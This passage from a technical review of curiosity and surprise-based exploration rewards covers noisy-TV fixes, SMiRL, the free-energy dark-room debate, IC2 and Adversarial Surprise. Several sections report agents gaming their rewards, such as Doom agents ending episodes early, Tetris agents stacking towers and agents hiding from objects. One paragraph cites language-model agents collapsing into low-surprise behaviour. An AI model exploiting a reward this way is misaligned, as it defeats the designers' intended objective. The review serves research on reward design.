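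In a grid world, one otherwise useless action filled about half of the next observation with random values. An ordinary prediction-error agent visited far fewer states with this action available, while the aleatoric mapping agent was almost unaffected. In Mario and Space Invaders with the random photographs, the aleatoric mapping agent beat RND, inverse-dynamics features and ordinary prediction error on pixels. Without the photographs, RND and inverse-dynamics features did better than both the aleatoric mapping agent and ordinary prediction error on pixels. In Bank Heist, adding the aleatoric correction to an inverse-dynamics agent made it explore more of the maze but score fewer points.

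The method's weakness is that the second predictor learns the usual size of the first predictor's error, whatever its cause. If it does so before the first predictor has learned how the environment works, the agent loses its reward for something it could still learn. The paper acknowledges that the method can't guarantee a clean separation of noise from learnable error, and that noise estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar places, where an exploring agent most needs them.

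Their settings for the two games, λ = 1 and η = 2 with negative rewards allowed, also penalized noise rather than just cancelling it. According to the formula, an agent facing pure noise loses as much reward as ordinary prediction error would have given it. In the four-room house, such an agent would have a reason to turn off the screen, though it could avoid the loss just as well by walking into a quiet room. With η = 1, it would have no reason to do either once it had learned all it could.

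### Disagreement between models

Another approach is to train several forward models and reward the agent where their predictions differ. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, used five models with different starting weights, each trained on a different random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

rⁱ = (1/k) Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖²

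where k is the number of models, fᵢ(x, a) is model i's prediction after action a in state x, and f̄ is the average of all the predictions.

In parts of the environment the agent has hardly visited, the models have little data and tend to disagree. With enough data, they should all predict the average outcome, even if the outcome is random. For the random light, they all end up predicting 0.5, so their disagreement is zero although each model's squared error is still 0.25. The disagreement shrinks gradually, because an estimate based on n observations of the light has a variance of about 0.25/n. The agent therefore still gets some reward from noise at first, and it gets more from noise that is more variable.

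The reward doesn't depend on the next observation, so the agent can compute it before acting. Pathak and colleagues used this to train the policy directly by gradient descent, without the usual trial and error of reinforcement learning. They found this efficient enough to train a real robot arm to interact with objects from scratch. On standard Atari games, with game rewards withheld, the disagreement method explored as well as or slightly better than earlier methods in most cases. Pathak and colleagues also report that the method doesn't get stuck in environments with random dynamics.

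The main drawback is the extra computation needed to train several models. *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares an ensemble of 26.47 million parameters with a single forward model of 2.65 million. Jarrett and colleagues point out that the models' predictions can also come to agree too early. The agent then loses its reward for places it hasn't learned about.

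An example in the 2019 paper shows how rewarding disagreement can also turn an agent away from things it controls. A robot arm can pick up and shake a bunch of keys, but predicting where each key will go is extremely hard. An agent rewarded for prediction error could keep playing with the keys indefinitely. If the agent is rewarded for disagreement within an ensemble, the models should eventually settle on similar poor predictions, and the agent would move on. That helps exploration, but the agent loses interest in the keys when its models stop improving, even though it can still move the keys.

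### Prediction with hindsight

Jarrett and colleagues ask how well the agent can explain an outcome after seeing it. In their example, a player bets on 6 in a hidden dice roll and loses. The player couldn't have predicted the loss, but can work out afterwards that the die showed something from 1 to 5. Given that, the loss follows from the rules, so the player has nothing more to learn about the game.

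They treat the next observation as a function of the current state, the action and a hidden variable z that contains all the randomness:

x′ = f(x, a, z)

One network, the generator, looks at what happened and proposes a value for z. Another, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the outcome from x, a and z. The reward is the average of

(1/λ) ‖x′ − f(x, a, z)‖² + log [p(z|x, a) / p(z)]

where λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first is the error that remains after the reconstructor has been told z. It would be useless alone, because the generator could copy the whole outcome into z and reduce the error to zero everywhere. The second term prevents this by penalising any z that depends on the state or the action, so that z can contain only what they don't predict. Another network estimates this term by learning to tell the z of a given step from those of other steps.

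In the house, z can be the number of the next picture. The reconstructor can then predict exactly what the agent will see at the screen, and since the draw doesn't depend on where the agent is or what it does, both terms fall to zero. The same is true with the remote control, because we can imagine that a new picture number is drawn at every step and the button controls only whether the screen shows it. The view behind an unopened door does depend on where the agent is, so the generator can't put it in z without a penalty, and the agent keeps earning a reward until the reconstructor has learned the view.

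The paper proves that the reward falls to zero with ideal networks, and that for a small enough λ the reward is at least the divergence between the true dynamics and the agent's model. The second result means the agent always gets some reward for going where its model is still wrong.

The experiments compare BYOL-Explore, an earlier prediction-error method that learns its own features, with BYOL-Hindsight, which is the same method with the new reward. In a small maze, the agents had to get past four blocks. Without noise, both of them and RND got past all four. When the blocks moved at random, BYOL-Explore rarely got beyond the second. When the action of doing nothing covered the next image with random pixels, BYOL-Explore chose that action endlessly. RND coped with the moving blocks but did badly with the pixels. BYOL-Hindsight explored the whole maze in every case, with three runs per setting.

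In Montezuma's Revenge with randomly repeated ("sticky") actions and no game reward, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress, while BYOL-Hindsight found most of the rooms. The two did equally well without sticky actions, so the correction seems to do little harm in a nearly deterministic game. BYOL-Hindsight also scored better on most of the ten hardest exploration games, but with only one run per game.

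"Curiosity in Hindsight" reports that BYOL-Hindsight scored far higher than BYOL-Explore on Bank Heist, and takes this as evidence that BYOL-Hindsight avoided the trap of regenerating banks. However, Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that agents scored higher when they fell into the trap than when they avoided it, so the score alone doesn't show which agent explored more.

Of the four repairs, this one seems closest to a measure of control. Since z is separate from the action, one could keep z fixed, change the action and predict how the outcome would differ. For the remote control, this would show that pressing the button changes the picture. But Jarrett and colleagues warn that such predictions from their model aren't guaranteed to be correct, and their reward depends only on how well the agent can explain what did happen.

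### Rewarding learning progress

Hou and colleagues developed a recent version of Schmidhuber's 1991 proposal to reward improvement in the model. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), updates the forward model at regular intervals and compares its error with the error expected from the previous version:

rⁱ = g(o, a) − log MSE

Here MSE is the current model's mean squared error on the observation that followed action a, and g is a second network that predicts what the logarithm of this error would have been before the last update. If an update halves the error, the reward is ln 2, or 0.69. The average error on the random light stays at 0.25, so its average reward is zero once g has learned to predict that error.

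The method uses a second network instead of comparing the old and new models directly, because a comparison with one old model can give a negative reward even when the agent has learned something, and an average over errors is steadier. The paper proves that the reward is at least a constant times the information the model gains from the data, and that the reward is zero only when the gain is zero. It also describes the reward as rising with information gain, but the proof doesn't establish that, since a lower bound allows a large reward with a small gain. The analysis also assumes the same Gaussian noise on all observations, whereas a noisy television affects only some of them.

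A test on images of handwritten digits shows how long noise can mislead these agents. In half of the task, a 0 is always followed by the same image of a 0. In the other half, a 1 is followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. The rewards for both halves fell to zero after about 150 training steps with LPM and about 400 with aleatoric mapping. Until then, the rewards from aleatoric mapping differed between the two halves.

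Hou and colleagues then measured exploration in a three-room maze with 2,176 possible states, averaging over ten runs. LPM visited more states than the other methods when one wall showed random pixels (1,434) and when doing nothing brought up a random photograph (1,340). Without noise, a method that rewards observations unlike those seen earlier in the episode visited the most (1,276).

They also compared several methods on a task in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. In the noisy version, the agent could freeze the car and receive random observations. The table shows the percentage of positions and speeds that agents covered, averaged over five runs:

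| Reward | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5 | 67.0 | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 | 33.1% |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 | 38.5% |
| Aleatoric mapping | 33.0 | 13.2 | 60.0% |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9 | 12.8 | 85.9% |

The collapse of inverse-dynamics features is the clearest result. LPM's score fell the least when noise was added, but without noise it scored well below the ensemble, and its lead in the noisy version is small given how much its runs varied (67.0 ± 14.6, against 61.0 ± 5.0). Aleatoric mapping did badly even without noise, so its low score in the noisy version is weak evidence of how well it filters noise. The comparison doesn't include the hindsight method.

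Rewarding learning progress works poorly for things that take a long time to learn. If the model's error stays flat for many updates before it starts to fall, the agent gets no reward in the meantime and may go elsewhere. It would treat a screen full of static and a difficult machine it could learn to operate the same way.

### Learnable things outside the agent's control

Suppose a room has two lamps. The agent operates one, and a timer turns the other on and off every ten steps. A forward model that can keep track of time can learn to predict both. Ensemble disagreement, hindsight, learning progress, and aleatoric mapping with the noise cancelled exactly would all reward the agent for learning about either lamp, and stop once it had learned. None of these rewards compares what happens after one action with what would have happened after another, so none favours the lamp that the agent can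 operate.

The tests don't separate the two either. The digit task involves no actions, so it shows only whether a method can tell learnable outcomes from random ones. The tests with action-dependent noise do involve a choice, but an agent succeeds by not taking the noisy action. The main measures, coverage and game score, don't require the agent to turn noise off.

For the same reason, an agent that merely stops earning reward from the screen in the four-room house has no lasting incentive to use the switch. It would need a penalty for seeing the pictures. The two-policy game of Fickinger and colleagues uses such a penalty to get an agent to act on the noise.

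## Rewarding predictability instead of surprise

Reversing the sign of the surprise reward can give an agent a reason to turn off the screen. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019), short for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning, does this by giving the agent more reward for states that resemble those it has already met in the current episode.

### Scoring each state against the episode so far

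The reward for reaching state sₜ is

r(sₜ) = log p(sₜ | θₜ₋₁)

where p is a density model and θₜ₋₁ stands for its parameters, which the agent has fitted to the states it has met since the episode began. At each step the agent acts, observes the new state, and takes the logarithm of the probability that the current density gives to that state. It then adds the state to its record and refits the density. A new episode starts with a new record. Meanwhile, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy on the rewards.

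The density can be very simple. For Tetris, Berseth and colleagues give each square of the board its own probability of holding a block, equal to the share of the episode's states in which it held one. If a square held a block in 1 of the last 10 states, finding it empty adds ln 0.9, or −0.11, to the reward, and finding it full adds ln 0.1, or −2.30. For Doom images and robot poses they use a separate Gaussian for each feature, which gives, up to a constant,

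r = −Σᵢ [log σᵢ + (sᵢ − μᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²)]

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the feature's mean and standard deviation over the episode so far.

The four-room house has 101 possible views: the 97 pictures, the blank screen and the three quiet rooms. Suppose the density starts with one imaginary sighting of each, and the agent watches 50 pictures before switching the screen off. The first blank view has a probability of 1/151 and a reward of −5.02. By the fiftieth blank view, the probability has risen to 50/200 and the reward to −1.39. If the agent had left the screen on, its reward at that step would have averaged about −4.7.

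The blank screen therefore earns different rewards at different moments, so the agent's state has to include the density. A policy given only the screen could not distinguish a moment when it earns −5.02 from one when it earns −1.39, or learn that staying makes later steps more rewarding. Berseth and colleagues give the policy the observation, θₜ, and the step number t, which matters because each new state shifts an average less as the episode goes on. With all three, the next density follows exactly from the current one and the next state, so the rules of the agent's problem stay fixed, as standard algorithms assume. A variant that compresses images with a variational autoencoder loses this property because the autoencoder keeps changing during training, but Berseth and colleagues report that this did no harm.

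This method rewards familiarity within an episode, which is narrower than predictability. The density does not depend on the previous state or the action, so the method also penalises changes that the agent could predict. For example, if a timer turns a lamp on for ten steps and off for ten, the agent receives a penalty of about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, per step, even if it can predict the timer perfectly. An agent that can reach the plug therefore has a reason to unplug the lamp.

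### When low surprise takes skill

Berseth and colleagues argue that the reward produces skills in unstable environments, where disruptive events happen without the agent causing them. In Tetris, pieces keep falling whether or not the player places them well. An agent rewarded for novelty can let the board fill up, but one rewarded for familiar boards has to keep clearing rows. The agent may have to accept more surprise at first. For example, a robot in changing weather makes unfamiliar observations while it builds a shelter, and steadier ones once it is inside.

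They estimated how unstable an environment is by training one agent with SMiRL and another with RND, which seeks novelty, and comparing the entropy of the states each visited with that of a random policy. The table gives the differences for some of the environments, averaged over three runs:

| Environment | RND minus random | SMiRL minus random | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, DefendTheLine | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
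| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Doom, TakeCover | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| River Raid | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

A strongly negative sum means that random behaviour already produces about as much variety as novelty-seeking does, while a surprise-minimising agent can remove a lot of it. Most of the Atari games they tried lack this pattern, and they expect SMiRL to do poorly on them. But the measure depends on how far SMiRL lowered entropy, so it identifies suitable environments only after someone has trained the agent. In River Raid, the SMiRL agent ended up with more entropy than a random one. Low entropy also doesn't show how the agent achieved it. In Assault, the agent became good at shooting ships but also hid at the left of the screen.

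### Tetris, Doom and a simulated humanoid

The Tetris experiment used a small board of 4 by 10 squares and pieces of three squares each. Berseth and colleagues counted deaths per episode and rows cleared. After 3,000 epochs of training, SMiRL agents no longer died, matching the performance of agents trained directly on a penalty for dying. Agents trained with RND or the Intrinsic Curiosity Module produced increasingly varied piles of blocks, and their scores got worse over time.

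In the two Doom environments, enemies throw fireballs at the agent, and the measure is how much damage it takes. SMiRL agents learned to dodge the fireballs, while the novelty-seeking agents again got worse.

The third group of tests used a simulated two-dimensional humanoid and counted the episodes in which it fell. In one test, the humanoid starts out sliding towards a cliff at 1 metre per second, and the SMiRL agent learned to brace itself against the ground at the edge. In another, it stands on a narrow pedestal while random forces push it and boxes fly at it, and the SMiRL agent learned to stay up. Novelty-seeking agents jumped off in both cases. On a treadmill, SMiRL agents learned to jump forward and stay on for longer, but they found a good walking gait only with an added bonus for novelty. In a separate walking task, adding SMiRL to the ordinary task reward sped up learning and reduced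 falls, especially when the density started with eight recordings of walking.

These agents clearly learned to act on their surroundings, but they did so after the experimenters had changed the training conditions to remove an easier way to avoid surprise. Doom agents otherwise learned to end the episode as quickly as possible, because the next one would begin in a familiar state, so the experimenters had to make them invulnerable during training. Tetris agents did something similar by piling pieces into a single tower, so the experimenters made the board reset while the episode and its density estimate continued.

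Closing it mattered less for the humanoid. With fixed-length episodes, falls still became rarer on the cliff and the pedestal, though the treadmill was difficult.

Rewarding predictability is safer when the agent also has a task, since the task gives it a reason not to quit. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) applies this reward, with a weight of 0.12, to an agent that sets energy prices, and reports steadier energy use in simulation.

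### The dark-room problem

SMiRL draws on neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, which holds that living things persist by avoiding surprising states. Free energy is an upper bound on surprise that an organism can evaluate, so keeping free energy low keeps surprise low. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (2009) explains that an organism can do this by improving its predictions or by acting so that what it senses matches them.

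Critics object that animals don't look for the dullest place they can find and stay there. *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012) discusses this objection as a conversation between Friston, Thornton and Clark. Thornton presents it as a dilemma. If surprise depends only on how often different sensations occur, the best policy is to enter the nearest dark room and never leave. If surprise depends on the agent's interpretation, and any interpretation is allowed, the theory is consistent with every possible behaviour and so explains none of them.

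Friston replies that surprise always depends on a model m, which includes the expectations an organism has from evolution and experience. A dark room lowers H(s), the entropy of the sensations alone, but the relevant quantity is surprise under m. Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 at any moment. Each moment in the dark then has a surprise of ln 100, or 4.61 nats, even if the darkness never changes. An animal adapted to caves expects darkness, so it stays. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) therefore treats the problem as a misunderstanding of the word "surprise".

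Sun and Firestone object in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020) that someone lying in a dark room can predict their growing hunger, so hunger gives a pure minimiser of prediction error no reason to get up. Saying that people predict they won't stay in dark rooms solves the problem, but one can explain any behaviour by adding a prediction that it will happen. They compare this with B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because it is self-reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky criticised as empty.

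Two groups replied. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, argue that organisms hold some favourable expectations firmly even when the evidence is against them. An animal in a famine, for example, still expects normal blood sugar and removes the error by finding food. They say the theory remains testable because everything else has to follow once an organism's body and initial expectations are specified. Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, argue that an agent minimising free energy over a long period has to consider what it could learn. The formula for expected free energy contains a term that rewards gaining information, so the agent has a reason to leave the room, even though doing so is surprising at first, because it will be able to predict better later.

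Sun and Firestone answer in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* by adding an intravenous drip and a thermostat to the dark room. People would still leave, even with every bodily expectation met. Sun and Firestone also argue that an expectation is optimistic only relative to what someone wants, so the reply brings back the desires that the theory was supposed to replace. They add that "long term" could mean a day or a lifetime. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024), though sympathetic to the free-energy principle, shares part of this criticism. It notes that the reply would make an agent that belongs in dark rooms "optimistic" about sitting in one.

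Whatever the answer for human minds, someone building an agent has to choose its model and time horizon. Friston's reply doesn't apply to SMiRL, whose density model starts afresh in each episode and soon adapts to darkness. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) argue similarly in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* that inborn expectations can dissolve the problem, but that a reward containing no preferences doesn't supply them. In an imitation experiment, Berseth and colleagues supplied such expectations by putting pictures of a chosen Tetris board into the record before play began. The agent arranged its blocks to resemble the pictures, but in effect the designer's pictures served as a task reward.

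In the four-room house, the agent earns the same reward for walking from the screen into a quiet room it has not yet visited that episode as it does for pressing the switch. That reward is −5.02 at first and −1.39 by the fiftieth step. If the door is closer than the switch, the agent earns more by leaving. The reward therefore encourages control only when control is the quickest way to a familiar view.

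*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), by an independent researcher, reports that language-model agents can also end up in a dark room when they are rewarded for correctly predicting their next observation. Training collapsed at every model size and every fixed reward weight tested. The only schedule that avoided collapse withdrew the reward early, while it was still helping. The paper attributes the collapse more to how the reward enters training than to what it rewards, so the result is weaker evidence against rewarding predictability in general than the title suggests.

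### Looking away

An agent that sees only part of its surroundings can avoid surprise without leaving the room. If it turns its camera to the wall, the pictures disappear from its observations just as they would if it pressed the switch. The derivation of SMiRL assumes that the agent observes the full state, which rules out looking away. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), a team that included several of SMiRL's designers, dropped this assumption in *Information is Power* and found that agents learned to hide from moving objects.

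Intrinsic Control via Information Capture (IC2) scores the agent's beliefs about the hidden state. A latent state-space model combines all past observations and actions into a belief qₜ, a probability distribution over what the state might be at step t. When a moving object goes out of view, qₜ in a good model spreads over the places the object could have reached, so the agent can't remove its uncertainty by looking away. The agent also keeps q̄, the average of its beliefs so far in the episode. This average is broad if the state is uncertain or keeps changing.

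Rhinehart and colleagues tried several rewards based on these quantities. To compare them, suppose that a particle jumps to one of eight cells at random at every step until the agent tags it, which stops it for good. An agent might never look at the particle, watch it constantly, or tag it and remember where it is. With a perfect model, and after enough steps for the averages to settle, the rewards per step are:

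| Reward | Formula | Looks away | Watches | Tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMiRL on observations | log p(oₜ) | 0 | −2.08 | 0 |
| Certainty | −H(qₜ) | −2.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Information gain | KL(qₜ‖prediction) | 0 | 2.08 | 0 |
| Niche creation | E[log q̄] under qₜ | −2.08 | −2.08 | 0 |
| IC2 | −KL(qₜ‖q̄) | 0 | −2.08 | 0 |
| Niche creation plus information gain | Sum of the two | −2.08 | 0 | 0 |

SMiRL on observations gives the same reward for tagging the particle as for ignoring it, and certainty gives the same reward for tagging it as for watching it. Niche creation, which is SMiRL applied to beliefs, is the only reward in the table that is highest for tagging alone. It is also close to a measure of control. If the agent can neither stop a cloud nor avoid it by looking elsewhere, the cloud lowers its reward by the same amount whatever it does, so differences in reward come from the things it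 can change.

In IC2 itself, Rhinehart and colleagues add the entropy of the current belief to niche creation to encourage exploration. In this idealised case, this makes permanent ignorance as rewarding as control, because a belief that always covers all eight cells never differs from its average.

The trained agents did not simply remain ignorant of their surroundings. The researchers tested them in three environments. In the first, a wall separates an empty room from a room with particles that the agent can tag. The larger version has 15 by 15 cells and five particles, and the agent sees only the 5 by 5 cells around it. In the second, a Doom arena, the agent can turn and shoot at approaching monsters but cannot move. The third is a large three-dimensional room with a bouncing box that the agent can freeze. The researchers measured how many particles the agent stopped, how many monsters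 it killed, how long it kept the box captured and how much of the time these objects were in view. They trained each method three times and tested it on a total of 150 episodes.

Agents gained the most control overall when rewarded with either IC2 or the sum of niche creation and information gain. Agents rewarded for information gain alone found the moving objects and watched them without interfering. SMiRL agents mostly hid, so they scored low on both control and visibility. Rewarding estimated empowerment did not lead to control either.

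The agents' behavior partly matches the table. The sum of niche creation and information gain rewards watching as much as tagging, and agents trained on it tended to pin the box against a wall, where it kept bouncing, while IC2 agents usually froze it. In the Doom arena, IC2 agents kept turning and shot monsters reliably. Agents rewarded for niche creation alone shot the first monsters they saw, then swung back and forth over the area they had cleared, which kept other monsters out of view. The reward should discourage looking away like this, so their model may not have kept enough uncertainty about monsters out of view. The table also doesn't cover how an agent finds the objects, and the extra terms in the two most successful rewards may have helped with that.

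The measures of stopping, killing and capturing are direct evidence of control. But the agent could affect every moving object in these tests, so the results don't show whether agents learn to tell controllable objects from similar ones they can't influence. The reward also applies equally to moving things that are alive.

The evidence about representation is weaker. Rhinehart and colleagues show images reconstructed from the agent's beliefs, and the policy takes those beliefs as input. An agent that tracks and tags particles is therefore probably using some record of where they are. But the model represents the particles because they help explain what the agent sees, and it would represent an uncontrollable object for the same reason.

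An agent can only have beliefs about objects it has come across. If its model has never learned that particles exist, the agent can stand still in the empty room without any uncertainty about them. Rhinehart and colleagues therefore train a second policy that goes where an ensemble of models disagrees, and use its experience to improve the model. Similarly, in a maze with pursuing enemies, SMiRL reached the safe room only when its reward included a bonus for visiting new places. In both methods, seeking novelty helps the agent avoid surprise. Fickinger and colleagues instead make the two goals compete by giving one policy a SMiRL-like reward and another policy the opposite reward, and having them take turns in the same episode.

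## Adversarial Surprise: a game between two policies

If an agent is rewarded equally for seeking and avoiding the same surprise, the two rewards cancel out. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that weighting one reward more heavily still amounts to either seeking surprise or avoiding it. Fickinger and colleagues' Adversarial Surprise avoids this problem by using two policies, one rewarded for seeking surprise and the other for avoiding it.

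The Explore policy tries to leave the agent in a situation that will stay surprising. The Control policy then takes over and tries to get back to familiar observations. The competition is meant to make both policies improve, since Explore has to find a harder situation whenever Control learns to handle the current one. If this works, the agent should reach most of its environment and learn to quiet the parts that produce noise.

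### How the game works

An episode proceeds as follows:

1. A density model p(o) of the agent's observations starts with an empty record.
2. Explore acts for k steps and earns nothing for what it observes on the way.
3. Control acts for k steps. It earns log p(o) at each step in the second half of its turn and nothing in the first half.
4. Explore receives the negative of Control's total, as a single reward for the last step of its own turn.
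5. The policies keep alternating until the episode ends, while the density model learns from new observations.

Control's total for a turn is

R = Σ log p(oₜ)

where the sum runs over the second half of the turn. Explore receives −R, so whatever one policy gains, the other loses.

Explore is rewarded only for how surprising Control's later observations are, so it gains nothing by watching random pictures itself. It has to leave the agent where Control will still be surprised half a turn later. The first half of Control's turn is unscored, which gives Control time for actions that are surprising at first but reduce surprise later, such as crossing a room full of flashing lights to reach a switch. Fickinger and colleagues found that leaving this half unscored helped.

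Each policy has its own neural network, and a standard algorithm trains both. As in SMiRL, both networks receive the density model's parameters and the current step number along with the last four observations.

In the grid worlds, the density model divides the agent's view into a 7 by 7 grid of squares and estimates the probability of 12 kinds of content for each square separately. In Atari and Doom, it fits a separate Gaussian to each pixel of four small frames. Because the model ignores connections between squares or pixels, it can overstate surprise. Suppose exactly one of two lamps is always on, and each is on half the time. The true entropy of the pair is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the model gives each of the four possible arrangements a probability of 1/4 and therefore a surprise of 1.39 nats.

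Fickinger and colleagues prove that the average surprise under the density model is at least the entropy of the observations. This helps Control, because low surprise then guarantees low entropy. Explore has no matching guarantee of high entropy, because it can also raise surprise by finding observations that the model describes badly, such as the two lamps.

According to the paper's main text, the model learns from whatever the agent observes during the episode, but the appendix says that only observations from the scored half of Control's turns enter the model's record. If Explore's observations also count, Explore can increase its reward by watching the screen during its own turn. This fills the record with different pictures, which lowers the probability the model assigns to everything Control sees later, including a blank screen. The examples below follow the appendix.

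The experimenters also choose how long each policy acts, depending on whether they want more exploration or more control. In most of the grid worlds, each policy had two turns of 32 steps, so an episode lasted 128 steps. In Atari and Doom, Explore acted for 64 steps at a time and Control for 128, so Control acted for two-thirds of the steps.

### The game in the four-room house

Suppose the four rooms are too far apart for Control to walk between them during its turn, but it has time to reach the switch in the fourth room when it starts there. Explore then decides which room Control will be in. If Control always turns off the screen, it sees a single view in each room once scoring begins, which is the blank screen in the fourth room and a quiet view in each of the other three.

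Let μᵢ be the share of Explore's turns that end in room i. The entropy of what Control sees is

H = −Σ μᵢ log μᵢ

This is largest when all four shares are 1/4, which gives ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Explore therefore does best by visiting the four rooms equally often.

The result is very different if Control hasn't yet learned to use the switch. Explore then does best by leaving the agent in front of the screen in 97% of its turns, just like an agent that simply maximises the entropy of its observations. Between these extremes, suppose Control turns off the screen in a proportion c of its turns there. The entropy of what it sees in that room is

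h = −c log c − (1 − c) log[(1 − c)/97]

and Explore's best division of its turns gives the screen room a weight of exp(h), compared with 1 for each quiet room:

| How often Control turns off the screen | Explore's best share of turns in the screen room | Entropy of what Control sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 4.61 |
| 50% | 87% | 3.12 |
| 90% | 42% | 1.65 |
| 99% | 27% | 1.41 |
| 100% | 25% | 1.39 |

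Explore keeps bringing the agent back to the screen while Control still has something to learn there, and Explore spreads its visits more evenly as Control improves. This is the design's most attractive feature. The repairs to prediction-error rewards estimate the noise and discount it, whereas in Adversarial Surprise the noise stops producing reward because the agent has learned to turn it off.

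However, the reward encourages Explore to visit all four rooms only if it has at least four turns per episode. Suppose the density model starts with a count of one for each of the house's 101 views, and Control spends its first 16 scored steps in one room. If Explore leaves the agent in the same room for the next turn, the first scored view has a probability of 17/117 and a surprise of 1.93 nats. In a different room, it has a probability of 1/117 and a surprise of 4.76 nats, so Explore gets more reward by changing rooms. But the density model resets at the start of each episode, so an Explore policy with only two turns per episode can earn just as much by using the same two rooms every time.

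The distance between the rooms also matters. If they are close together, Control can walk to the same quiet room on every turn, wherever Explore leaves the agent. Control then doesn't need the switch, because it sees the same view at the end of each turn, so the entropy is zero and Explore can't raise it.

### What the theorem assumes and guarantees

Fickinger and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the game takes the agent to within T steps of every state, where T is the length of Control's turn. They define the distance between two states as the number of steps the agent needs to be certain of getting from one to the other, in whichever direction takes longer. They call a state a dark room if no other state's observations have lower entropy. In the house, the dark rooms are the three quiet rooms and the fourth room with its screen off.

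The theorem has four conditions:

- The environment is a block MDP, so no two states can produce the same observation.
- Every state has a dark room within distance T.
- From every state, Control has a way to be certain of being in a dark room after exactly T steps.
- If Control can get from a state to a dark room within T steps, it can also get back within T steps.

The conclusion is that if both policies play perfectly, every state lies within distance T of some state that the agent visits.

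The proof splits observation entropy into the same two parts that explain the attraction of a noisy screen. Control can always finish in a dark room, so it keeps the entropy of each state's observations at its minimum. Explore can then increase the total only by spreading the agent's visits over more dark rooms. Because every state has a dark room nearby, this takes the agent close to every state.

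The theorem therefore takes control as a premise and derives exploration from it. In the house with distant rooms, the third condition holds only if Control can reach the switch and press it in time. The proof assumes that Control can and will do this, but doesn't show that Control will learn to, or how much training that would take.

The theorem also assumes that Explore can directly choose how often Control starts in each state. In practice, Explore has to move the agent there from wherever Control left it, in a limited number of steps.

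The other conditions exclude some ordinary forms of control. If a switch turned the lights off for good, the agent could not get back from the dark state to the lit one, which would break the fourth condition. Adding a switch to the four-room house also stops it from being a block MDP, because the state now includes whether the screen is on, and an agent in a quiet room gets the same view either way. The grid worlds in the experiments almost certainly break this condition too, since an agent that sees only a small window will get the same view in many places.

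The guarantee can be very weak. If the environment is small enough for the agent to get from anywhere to a particular dark room and back within T steps, the agent can finish every turn in that room and the theorem's conclusion still holds, because the room is within one turn of everything else. The proof assumes that Explore can spread the agent over all the dark rooms, but Control does better by using the same one every time, because that reduces the entropy of the states to zero.

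The guarantee is stronger in the house with distant rooms, because the agent has to visit at least one state in each room. A longer turn makes the third condition easier to meet, because Control has more time to reach a dark room, but it also makes the conclusion weaker, because more of the environment lies within one turn of any given state.

The theorem also describes a simpler game than the one the agents play. It scores only the last observation of Control's turn and uses the true distribution of observations, whereas the algorithm scores half the turn with a density model that restarts each episode.

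Fickinger and colleagues seem to have become more cautious about the theory. In the workshop abstract, they said that under certain assumptions the game pushes the agent to explore the hidden states fully, while earlier techniques will not. In the abstract of the longer preprint, they say that the method "has the potential to be applied" to exploring noisy, partly observed environments.

### Rooms visited and switches pressed

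Fickinger and colleagues compared how Adversarial Surprise, SMiRL, Random Network Distillation (RND) and asymmetric self-play explored their grid worlds of dark rooms and flashing lights. In asymmetric self-play, one policy sets tasks by acting and another tries to copy or reverse what it did. All the agents learned from intrinsic reward alone. The researchers counted the rooms each agent visited over all of training and within a single episode.

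Adversarial Surprise visited the most rooms on both measures. According to the paper, the flashing lights distracted RND, while SMiRL stayed in empty rooms or turned to face a wall. Asymmetric self-play also did badly with noise, because the policy that sets the tasks can leave the lights in a random pattern that the other policy cannot reproduce.

This is good evidence that the game can avoid two problems that simpler rewards have. But the methods it was compared with have known weaknesses in noisy or partly observed environments. The paper cites ensemble disagreement, which is designed to stop rewarding the agent for noise, but does not include it in the comparison. It also doesn't list a randomly acting agent among its baselines, which would have shown how many rooms an agent visits without learning anything.

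The counts of switch presses are more direct evidence of control. Asymmetric self-play and RND never learned to press the switch, while the standard version of Adversarial Surprise pressed it about as often as SMiRL did. Since Control's reward is nearly the same as SMiRL's, the pressing probably comes from the reward for low surprise, which doesn't need an opponent. The game seems to add exploration, since Adversarial Surprise was the only one of the four methods that both pressed switches and visited many rooms.

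A variant that empties the density model's record after each pair of turns pressed the switch more often than SMiRL. "Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise" suggests this is because the agent no longer gains by returning to places it saw earlier in the episode, and so has a stronger reason to quiet its surroundings at once. But emptying the record also removes Explore's reason to choose a new room. In the four-room house, each quiet view would be equally surprising at the start of every turn, whether or not the agent had already been there. The paper tests this variant only on the switch task, so it is unclear whether it still explores well.

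The number of presses also depends on how often the agent has a chance to press. If Explore keeps taking the agent into rooms with flashing lights, Control will have more switches to press, even if it is no better at using them. Counting presses per visit to these rooms would correct for this.

### Learning to close the door

To see whether competing leads the policies to learn more complex behaviour, Fickinger and colleagues used a smaller grid with one noisy room and one dark room. A door connects them, and its position changes between episodes. The agent starts in the noisy room with the door open. Control acts for 32 steps, then Explore for 32, then Control for another 32.

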